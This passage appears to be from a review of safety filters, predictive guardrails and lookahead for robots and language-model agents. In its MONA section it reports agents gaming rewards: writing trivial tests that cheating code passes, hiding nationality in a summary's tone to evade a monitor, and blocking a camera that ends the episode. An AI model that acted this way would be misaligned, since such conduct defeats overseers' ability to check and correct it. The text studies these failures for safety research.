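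Even an uncertainty-aware filter can miss an error if its networks all make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle whether it used LatentSafe or UNISafe.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. It draws a region around the next prediction, based on the size of recent errors, and uses the lowest reachability value in that region. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the lowest value fell, and the safety policy steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also guarantee a limit on how often the true latent state lies outside the region, but not on how often the robot fails. Like the planner that Srinivasan and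 colleagues tested on a quadcopter, the filter must observe some errors before it can adapt to them.

The latent state may also leave out what determines safety, such as an obstacle's exact position, which may contribute little to the model's training objective. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, a filter must treat them alike, however good its critic is. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells to measure the resulting loss. Suppose 200 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action must then refuse at least those 200, or 20% of the safe actions.

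One experiment compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task: to train a classifier on an existing world model, to train the world model itself, and to train a separate encoder for the filter. The separate encoder distinguished safe from unsafe actions best. At the same permitted error rate, set by conformal prediction, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

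## Language-model agents that predict consequences before acting

A language model that operates a web browser or a computer can reach irrecoverable states, just as a car can. For example, if it deletes the only copy of some tax records, nothing goes wrong until the tax office asks for them, but no action after the deletion can prevent that failure. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, point out that ordinary websites are full of irreversible actions, such as submitting an order. An agent therefore can't search for a good plan on a live website by trying actions and going back. It can do so on a test copy, because the search program can reset the copy and repeat the earlier steps.

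A language-model agent can predict the results of an action before taking it. Language models learn from large amounts of text about websites and programs, so they can often describe what an action will do. This lets them serve as world models without training in the agent's own environment.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes on a laptop. The agent makes each decision in four steps:

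1. *Propose.* A language model lists a few candidate actions.
2. *Predict.* For each candidate, a language model describes the state that would follow.
3. *Score.* A language model rates each description for progress and for harm.
4. *Act, revise or ask.* The agent carries out the candidate with the most progress among those below a harm limit. If there are none, it proposes new candidates, using the predicted harm as feedback, or asks the user.

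| Candidate | Predicted result | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Empty the downloads folder | Frees 30 GB, but destroys the only copy of the tax records | 1 | 0.9 |
| Delete the system logs | Frees 22 GB, but nobody could later trace a break-in | 1 | 0.7 |
| Clear the package cache | Frees 12 GB; programs can download the packages again | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With a harm limit of 0.5, the agent clears the cache. It then needs another 8 GB, but both remaining candidates exceed the limit. It can revise one of them, such as by moving the logs to an external disk, or ask whether the user needs the downloads. An agent that scored only progress would have deleted the downloads or the logs immediately.

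This works only if the agent mentions the tax records in its prediction. If it has seen only the folder's name and size, it must list the contents before making the prediction.

### WebDreamer

Gu and colleagues applied this procedure to web browsing in an agent called WebDreamer, but without a harm score. The main version prompts GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to predict outcomes and score them. A predicted outcome scores 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 otherwise. WebDreamer averages the scores from several predictions for each action.

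On VisualWebArena, a set of test websites, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks. An agent without lookahead completed 17.6%, and a tree search that tried real actions and reset the sites completed 26.2%. WebDreamer took three to four minutes per task, while the tree search took 12 to 16. On live websites, where tree search is impractical, lookahead raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on a set of 100 tasks and from 20% to 25% on a set of 104. When Gu and colleagues had the language model rate actions without first predicting their results, most of the improvement disappeared.

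Predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one. For the later steps, the language model tended to predict convenient actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every candidate action seemed to lead somewhere useful.

These tests measured only task success. Nothing in WebDreamer makes it avoid a harmful action unless the harm also interferes with the task.

### Guardrails that predict harm

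Many safety filters for language-model agents, called *guardrails*, judge only whether the current action looks safe, so they can miss delayed harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The change looks harmless, but it breaks other programs that depend on the old version. Harm can also build up over several routine steps. In an example from *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026), an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it.

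SafePred uses a single prompt to have a large language model predict an action's immediate effect on the screen and its long-term effect on the task, and identify any safety rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and must revise its action and its plan. SafePred doesn't simulate the intermediate steps, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable. It also needs written rules. Chen and colleagues took these from the papers that introduced the benchmarks they used, which gave SafePred unusually good information about which hazards to look for.

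SafeMCP (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next state and, before the agent chooses an action, removes tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state. For example, an agent that can't switch off a firewall may open one specific port instead. A second check blocks individual actions. Wang, Ren and colleagues claim that every state outside the unsafe set offers an action with no risk of entering that set, but this is guaranteed only when outcomes are certain.

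*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail called VANGUARD to summarise how the agent's run will probably continue, then judge whether it is safe. Half of the reward for a summary depends on how closely it matches what actually happened, and half on how often it leads to correct judgements. A summary with a similarity of 0.6 that leads to three correct judgements out of four earns a reward of about 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. When VANGUARD was trained with only one half of the reward, the agent completed only 35% to 39% of harmless tasks on one benchmark, compared with 68% with both.

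DreamGuard replaces written predictions with a small recurrent world model similar to Dreamer's. The model estimates the immediate danger of an action and the danger building up over the run. The guardrail learns to respond to early signs of harm because the training target for the second estimate is 1 at the first harmful step and the step before it, then shrinks for earlier steps. With a decay constant of 2, the targets two and three steps before the harm are 0.61 and 0.37.

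Only SafeMCP and VANGUARD use reinforcement learning, and both use it to train the guardrail, leaving the agent unchanged. The main versions of WebDreamer and SafePred rely on prompting, but both also have smaller versions trained on examples, as DreamGuard was. *SeerGuard* (2026), which is designed for phone agents, first screens the user's instruction and then predicts the consequence of each action.

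The table gives the developers' own results, all from simulated or sandboxed environments.

| Guardrail | Harm prevented | Effect on harmless work | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Tasks with a rule violation fell from 13% to 1% (OS-Harm) and from 45% to 2% (WASP) | Task success rose from 22% to 35% and from 63% to 98% | 1.9 times the tokens and 3 times the time on OS-Harm |
| VANGUARD | Successful attacks fell from 17% to 5% (AgentDojo) and from 84% to 8% (LPS-Bench) | Success on harmless AgentDojo tasks stayed at 68% | A written forecast and a judgement at every step |
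| DreamGuard | Detected 96% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift and 74% to 77% on three other benchmarks | False alarms in 4% of safe runs on SafetyDrift and 10% to 29% on the others | 0.025 seconds per action |

Lin and colleagues used conformal prediction on safe SafetyDrift runs to set DreamGuard's alarm thresholds. False-alarm rates were higher outside SafetyDrift, which suggests that this calibration doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar tasks.

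### Prediction compared with checks on the present action

Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that checks only the current action, using the same language model for both. SafePred followed the rules in 99% of OS-Harm tasks and HarmonyGuard in 93%. Task success was 35% with SafePred and 24% with HarmonyGuard. But when guardrails only had to label recorded steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was almost no better than the best ones without prediction. It was right 90.6% of the time, compared with about 89.5% for them. It also raised false alarms on 4.5% of safe steps, while one of the others did so on only 2.5%. Much of SafePred's advantage may therefore come from its advice on how to revise a plan.

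The evidence on delayed harm is even weaker. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, an improvement of three tasks. SafePred's published success rate of 35% on these tasks appears to be the rate for all 100. The other results imply that the agent succeeded on 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations.

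*JANUS* offers a better test, because Xiong and colleagues removed the forecast and kept the rest of the system. On LPS-Bench, which tests long-term planning, 21.1% of attacks succeeded against a version trained without forecasting. The rate was 16.3% when the guardrail had learned to forecast but didn't write a forecast before judging, 7.5% when it did write one, and 5.3% when it was given the true future instead. Forecasting clearly helped in this experiment, and perfect forecasts would have helped only a little more. But a language model invented the tool results in VANGUARD's training data, and another language model supplied the labels.

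The main benefit of prediction in DreamGuard was fewer false alarms. When Lin and colleagues had it judge the current state instead of the predicted next state, it detected almost as many unsafe runs on one benchmark, but its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 25%.

### How well language models predict delayed harm

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured the predictions separately from the agent's decisions. They gave seven language models the early part of a recorded run and a proposed action. The models had to predict whether that action, or a particular one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule.

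Overall accuracy was often high, but as with SafeDreamer's cost predictor, high accuracy can hide many missed dangers. If 10 of 100 actions break a rule and a model flags three of them with no false alarms, it is 93% accurate but has missed 70% of the violations. In several of the models tested, the share of violations detected fell sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy changed little. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model built to predict how agents' environments change, stayed comparatively steady when it judged later risks directly.

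These predictions are harder in one respect than a robot planner's, because the model must also predict what the agent will do next. It may predict the effects of deleting a folder exactly and still miss that the agent will delete one four steps later. The low detection rates therefore don't show how well language models would predict the effects of a complete plan.

### Acting on the prediction

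Independent tests of predictive guardrails have been less favourable than the developers' own. When Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on SafetyDrift, it detected 37% of unsafe runs, raised false alarms in 44% of safe ones, and took about 8 seconds per check. Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival system trained on other SafetyDrift runs, and the published percentages suggest that they tested only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. Even so, SafePred's results on its original benchmarks don't hold on every benchmark.

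Zhao and colleagues tested the general approach of predicting consequences before acting, with four language models as agents. In one setting, the agent could choose whether to consult a world model. In another, modelled partly on SafePred, a prediction of harm blocked the action until the agent revised it. The table compares the blocking setting with a setting without prediction, on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The first two columns of results are scores out of 100.

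| Agent | Following rules, office tasks | Completing office tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four agents follow the rules better in office tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less work. In household tasks, only one agent improved. Average tokens per task rose 6.3-fold in office tasks and 3.2-fold in household tasks.

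Predictions helped less when agents could choose whether to request them. Agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks, and two of the four agents followed the office rules less well with the world model than without it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise found that many agents rarely used such a tool, and that larger or more capable agents were less likely to use it. When agents did use it, they often considered only one possible future or overrode the prediction with their own overconfident reasoning.

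Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. They replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, but the guardrail still used the original risk judgement to decide what to block. Qwen's rule-following score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. They take this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on valid predictions, though only the explanations were invalid. When they reversed the judgement as well, the rule-following score reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that does so little has few chances to break a rule.

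In a more informative test, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result, rather than a prediction, before allowing the action. Qwen scored 84.7 for following rules, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Knowing exactly what the next action does evidently isn't enough to prevent harm that comes from a later action or that the safety checks don't recognise.

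A forecast that wrongly shows no risk may also reassure an agent into skipping a precaution it would otherwise have taken. In one recorded run, an agent received a forecast of zero risk, treated it as confirmation and published its material without checking further. Other agents in the study noticed dangers without a world model, including one that turned off a fan before cleaning it.

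## Hazards nobody has labelled, and the case against far-sighted agents

A planner avoids only the harms included in its cost function. Suppose a robot must carry a box across a room. It earns 100 points for delivery and loses 1 point per step. The designer sets a cost of 1 for breaking a vase and limits expected cost to 0.05.

| Route | Steps | Reward | Expected cost | Actual harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
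| Between the vases | 12 | 88 | 0.2 | 20% chance of a broken vase |
| Across freshly painted floor | 14 | 86 | 0 | Ruined paint |
| Around the edge of the room | 20 | 80 | 0 | None |

The planner rejects the route between the vases and drives through the wet paint, which earns 6 points more than going around. Its model may predict the wheel tracks exactly, but the cost function has no term for them. The vase penalty caused the damage, because without it the robot would have driven between the vases and not touched the paint.

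A longer horizon or a more accurate model doesn't supply the missing label, and a wider search makes the planner more likely to find the painted route. Safety filters have the same problem, because someone must define failure before a filter can test for it.

### Labels from preferences and reasons

People can often recognise a hazard that they never thought to write down. MBHI and the latent safety filters use this ability by having people label individual states or images. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, instead ask people to compare short predicted futures. Their method, DROPJ, works as follows in a car-racing game:

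1. Train a world model on 600 recorded drives, including some unsafe ones.
2. Have a person drive inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times.
3. Show the person pairs of 20-step clips from these drives and ask whether each clip is safe. If both are, ask which one is better.
4. Train a reward model on the answers.
5. In use, run random action sequences through the world model and follow the one with the highest predicted reward.

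The reward model assigns a total reward to each clip, R₁ and R₂, and predicts the probability that the person prefers the first:

$$p=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} .$$

Training moves p towards a label. The label is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first, and 0.5 if the clips are equally good or both unsafe. With a label of 0.75, the best fit is a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, between the clips. With a label of 1, no finite gap is large enough, so training keeps widening the gap. An unsafe clip therefore tends to end up scoring much further below a safe one than a slow clip does below a fast one.

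Kazantzidis and colleagues present this priority for safety as a theorem, but their proof shows only that safety labels have a stronger effect on a reward model that is still uncertain. DROPJ also combines safety and progress into a single number, so a plan that earns enough reward can still include some driving on the grass.

The 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes. Over ten test drives, asking about safety significantly reduced the car's time on the grass compared with asking only for preferences, though the car earned less reward than with the better preference-only version. With labels from a second person, the car earned a similar reward and never drove on the grass. A model-free agent trained on the game's own reward earned about a third more, but spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass.

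Mistakes mattered most in comparisons that included an unsafe clip. DROPJ still performed well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it failed when they corrupted more than about 15% of the answers about pairs that included an unsafe one. The two people comparing clips disagreed on only 2% of the unsafe comparisons that both answered, but they both skipped 172 of 600 comparisons, partly because the world model had generated impossible scenes.

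A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, each with its own label strength. When the researchers lowered the strength for grass from 1 to 0.98, the car hit very few potholes and no other cars, but it drove on the grass more often to keep its distance from them. This resembles the wet-paint problem, except that the designer had labelled both hazards and could restore the balance, whereas a hazard that never appears in the clips would get no label.

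### Risk learned from demonstrations

Agents can also learn which actions are dangerous from recorded demonstrations, but a demonstration that ends safely may include steps that nearly caused an accident. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) therefore does not treat every uneventful step as safe. Its method, Safe Skill Planning, first learns *skills*, which are compressed descriptions of short action sequences. It then trains a network to predict the probability that using a skill in a given state will lead to a violation.

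An example counts as unsafe if a violation follows within the length of the skill. All other examples count as unlabelled, and the training loss allows for some of them being unsafe:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda L_1(D_p)+\max\big(-\xi,\;L_0(D_u)-\lambda L_0(D_p)\big).$$

D_p contains the known unsafe examples and D_u the unlabelled ones. L₁ is the average penalty for failing to predict "unsafe", and L₀ is the average penalty for failing to predict "safe". λ is the estimated share of unsafe examples, and ξ limits how far the corrected penalty can fall below zero. Suppose λ is 5%, and L₀ is 0.3 on the unlabelled examples and 2 on the known unsafe ones. The corrected penalty is 0.3 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.2. The subtraction removes the penalty the network would otherwise get for correctly flagging unsafe examples in the unlabelled data.

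Before each skill, the agent runs a cross-entropy search that keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted risk. The search ignores reward, which affects the choice only through the policy that proposes the first candidates. The agent has no world model, so it uses the risk network instead of rollouts.

Zhang and Guo tested the method on the four simulated robots that Thomas and colleagues used for SMBPO. The table gives 1,000 times the average reward per step divided by the number of violations during training. Higher is better. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

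| Robot | Safe Skill Planning | SMBPO | Recovery RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 28.7 ± 16.7 | 13.1 ± 13.2 |
| Cheetah | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 | 146.3 ± 22.0 |
| Hopper | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.9 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |

The advantage over SMBPO is clear only on the hopper, and it depends on the demonstrations. With a tenth of the data, the hopper score fell to 4.9, below SMBPO's.

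The demonstrations must also record each violation. If people always drove around the wet paint, the data would contain no accident involving paint, and the risk network would have no examples from which to learn to flag it. Training does keep the policy close to the demonstrated skills, which may give some protection against unlabelled hazards. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* learns directly from what people avoid. If skilled drivers repeatedly give up a shorter route, it infers that the route breaks some constraint.

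### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also try to discourage damage in general. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for preserving its ability to do other tasks later. In simplified form, the extra reward for a state s is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)} .$$

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, N_i(s) is the number of steps task i would take from s, and β sets the weight of the extra reward. If a task has become impossible, N_i is infinite and that task's term is zero.

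Suppose γ is 0.99, β is 10, and there is a 50% chance that someone will later ask the robot to bring them the vase, which takes 10 steps. Breaking the vase loses 10 × 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 4.5 points. If the robot loses 1 point per step, it will accept a detour of up to four steps to keep the vase intact, without the designer having to specify that breaking vases is bad.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) shows a similar effect in a simulated world of coloured blocks. To complete its first task, a short-sighted planner left a spare block in the blue region, then had to move it again when the next task needed that region. A planner that also considered the expected effort of future tasks put the block out of the way from the start, which took slightly more effort.

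However, the designer still has to specify which tasks matter. The agent loses nothing by driving through the paint unless some future task needs an unmarked floor. A task list may cover many hazards, but it misses harm to things that no task involves. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of tasks from human feedback, which brings back the problems of human labels.

The simple formula can also make the agent interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat the last slice of cake, a robot that might later have to serve cake gains reward by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the current state s with a baseline s′, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. They replace the exponent with max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)). If the person would have eaten the cake anyway, N_i(s′) is infinite, so the agent earns no reward for saving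 the cake.

This solution is less reliable when events are random. Suppose the person eats the cake with probability 1/2, and the robot simulates the baseline with a separate random draw. If the robot doesn't interfere, the cake survives in both the real and the simulated world with probability 1/4. If it takes the cake away, that probability rises to 1/2, so the robot again has an incentive to interfere. Using the same random draw for both worlds would remove the incentive, but a robot usually can't know what would have happened by chance. Krakovna and colleagues leave the random case to future work. They also say that their learned estimate of the extra reward needs to become more reliable at preventing side effects.

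### The case against optimising far ahead

So far, a missing label has meant that lookahead fails to help. There is also an argument that it can make matters worse:

1. The reward or cost leaves out something the designer cares about.
2. Some ways of exploiting this gap take several steps, and no single step achieves the exploit.
3. Training an agent to maximise reward over many steps makes it more likely to learn these exploits, because early steps get credit for the reward that follows.
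4. The overseer, the person or system that provides the reward, doesn't recognise the exploit and so doesn't correct it.

If all four hold, giving the agent a longer horizon can increase harm even when its model is perfect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls such exploits *multi-step reward hacking*. At least two of the steps must be necessary for the high return, and none of them can be sufficient alone. Flattering a user for a good rating doesn't qualify, because it takes only one step.

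The fourth premise is the most debatable. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought in early 2025 that overseers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. They expected this to become harder as agents learned strategies that people don't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. A baffling move that wins at Go is a good move because the reward is simply winning, but a baffling strategy that scores well on a flawed reward may be brilliant or harmful.

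### MONA: one step at a time

Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because each step looks sensible to the overseer.

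In one experiment, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. The reward for the tests had a weight of 0.1 and depended mainly on whether they were valid and correct. The reward for the code depended on how many tests it passed. Suppose a varied set of tests earns 0.1 and the code passes 60% of them, for a total of 0.7. Ten copies of one trivial test also earn 0.1, but the code passes them all, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours the trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step by itself, so both sets earn 0.1 and the agent has no incentive to make the tests easy.

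The ordinary agent learned to cheat. For a sorting problem, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. Both agents tried cheating during training, but only the ordinary one learned to rely on it.

In a second test, the language model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision in the data, while their finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. A "correct" decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for some nationalities, which the monitor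 didn't catch. MONA stayed at about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

This result is weaker evidence that monitoring teaches agents to hide their reasoning. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone of the summary.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the second box always adds more points than the extra steps subtract. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera, while the fully short-sighted MONA agent didn't learn to. MONA also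 made an agent that already blocked the camera stop doing so, which suggests that it works by changing the incentive as well as by limiting what the agent tries.

### What MONA costs, and later tests

MONA sacrifices strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues said AlphaGo's surprising move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They proved that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after each action, the agent's return is at least as high as the expert's. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, but it will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were still limited.

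It also does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming test, an agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

The method also depends on the quality of the approval. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Adding noise to the approval made the short-sighted agent fail at the task more often. An agent that optimised over somewhat more steps could still do well without cheating, but a designer would have to find a suitable number of steps without knowing how many the exploit takes.

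In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples. From the original project's released data, he confirmed that an ordinary neural-network agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and a MONA agent in none. In his own runs with learned approval, the best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with ideal approval. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so these runs don't show whether learned approval is safe.

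### Can foresight serve safety alone?

A defender of lookahead can reply that MONA restricts only the foresight an agent uses to gain reward. A safety filter uses foresight to reject actions, and it gets no reward for a second box in the hole. A designer could therefore train a policy with MONA and check its actions with a far-sighted filter. In Camera Dropbox, a filter that treats a blocked camera as a failure would prevent the exploit, and a longer horizon would only help it intervene earlier. This is a reasonable design, though Farquhar and colleagues didn't test it.

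However, most planners in this field don't separate the two uses of foresight. A constrained planner uses the same rollouts to pursue reward and to check cost. The cost limit rules out plans with labelled harms, and the planner then searches all the remaining plans for reward, including those that involve the painted floor.

An agent that plans ahead only for safety can also go wrong if it can influence how cost is measured. Suppose a camera detects broken vases and reports the cost. A policy that minimises total future cost can succeed by covering the camera, even if it gets no reward for anything else. Backup policies trained to avoid violations for as long as possible have the same incentive. The designer can label a covered camera as a failure, but only if they anticipate it.

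Using the filter's predictions to train the policy also breaks the separation. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the language model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, even though it still optimised one step at a time. A policy that loses reward whenever a rollout predicts harm could similarly learn which harmful actions the rollouts miss. Using the filter only to block actions, without training the policy on its decisions, avoids this particular incentive.

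Unlike a filter, an overseer who sees that the robot is about to cross wet paint can object even if nobody has listed paint as a hazard. But the overseer has to know that the paint is wet. Showing them the model's prediction of the whole plan would help, but their approval would then depend on simulated results of the agent's own behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues rank that arrangement fifth of six for safety, just above ordinary reinforcement learning.
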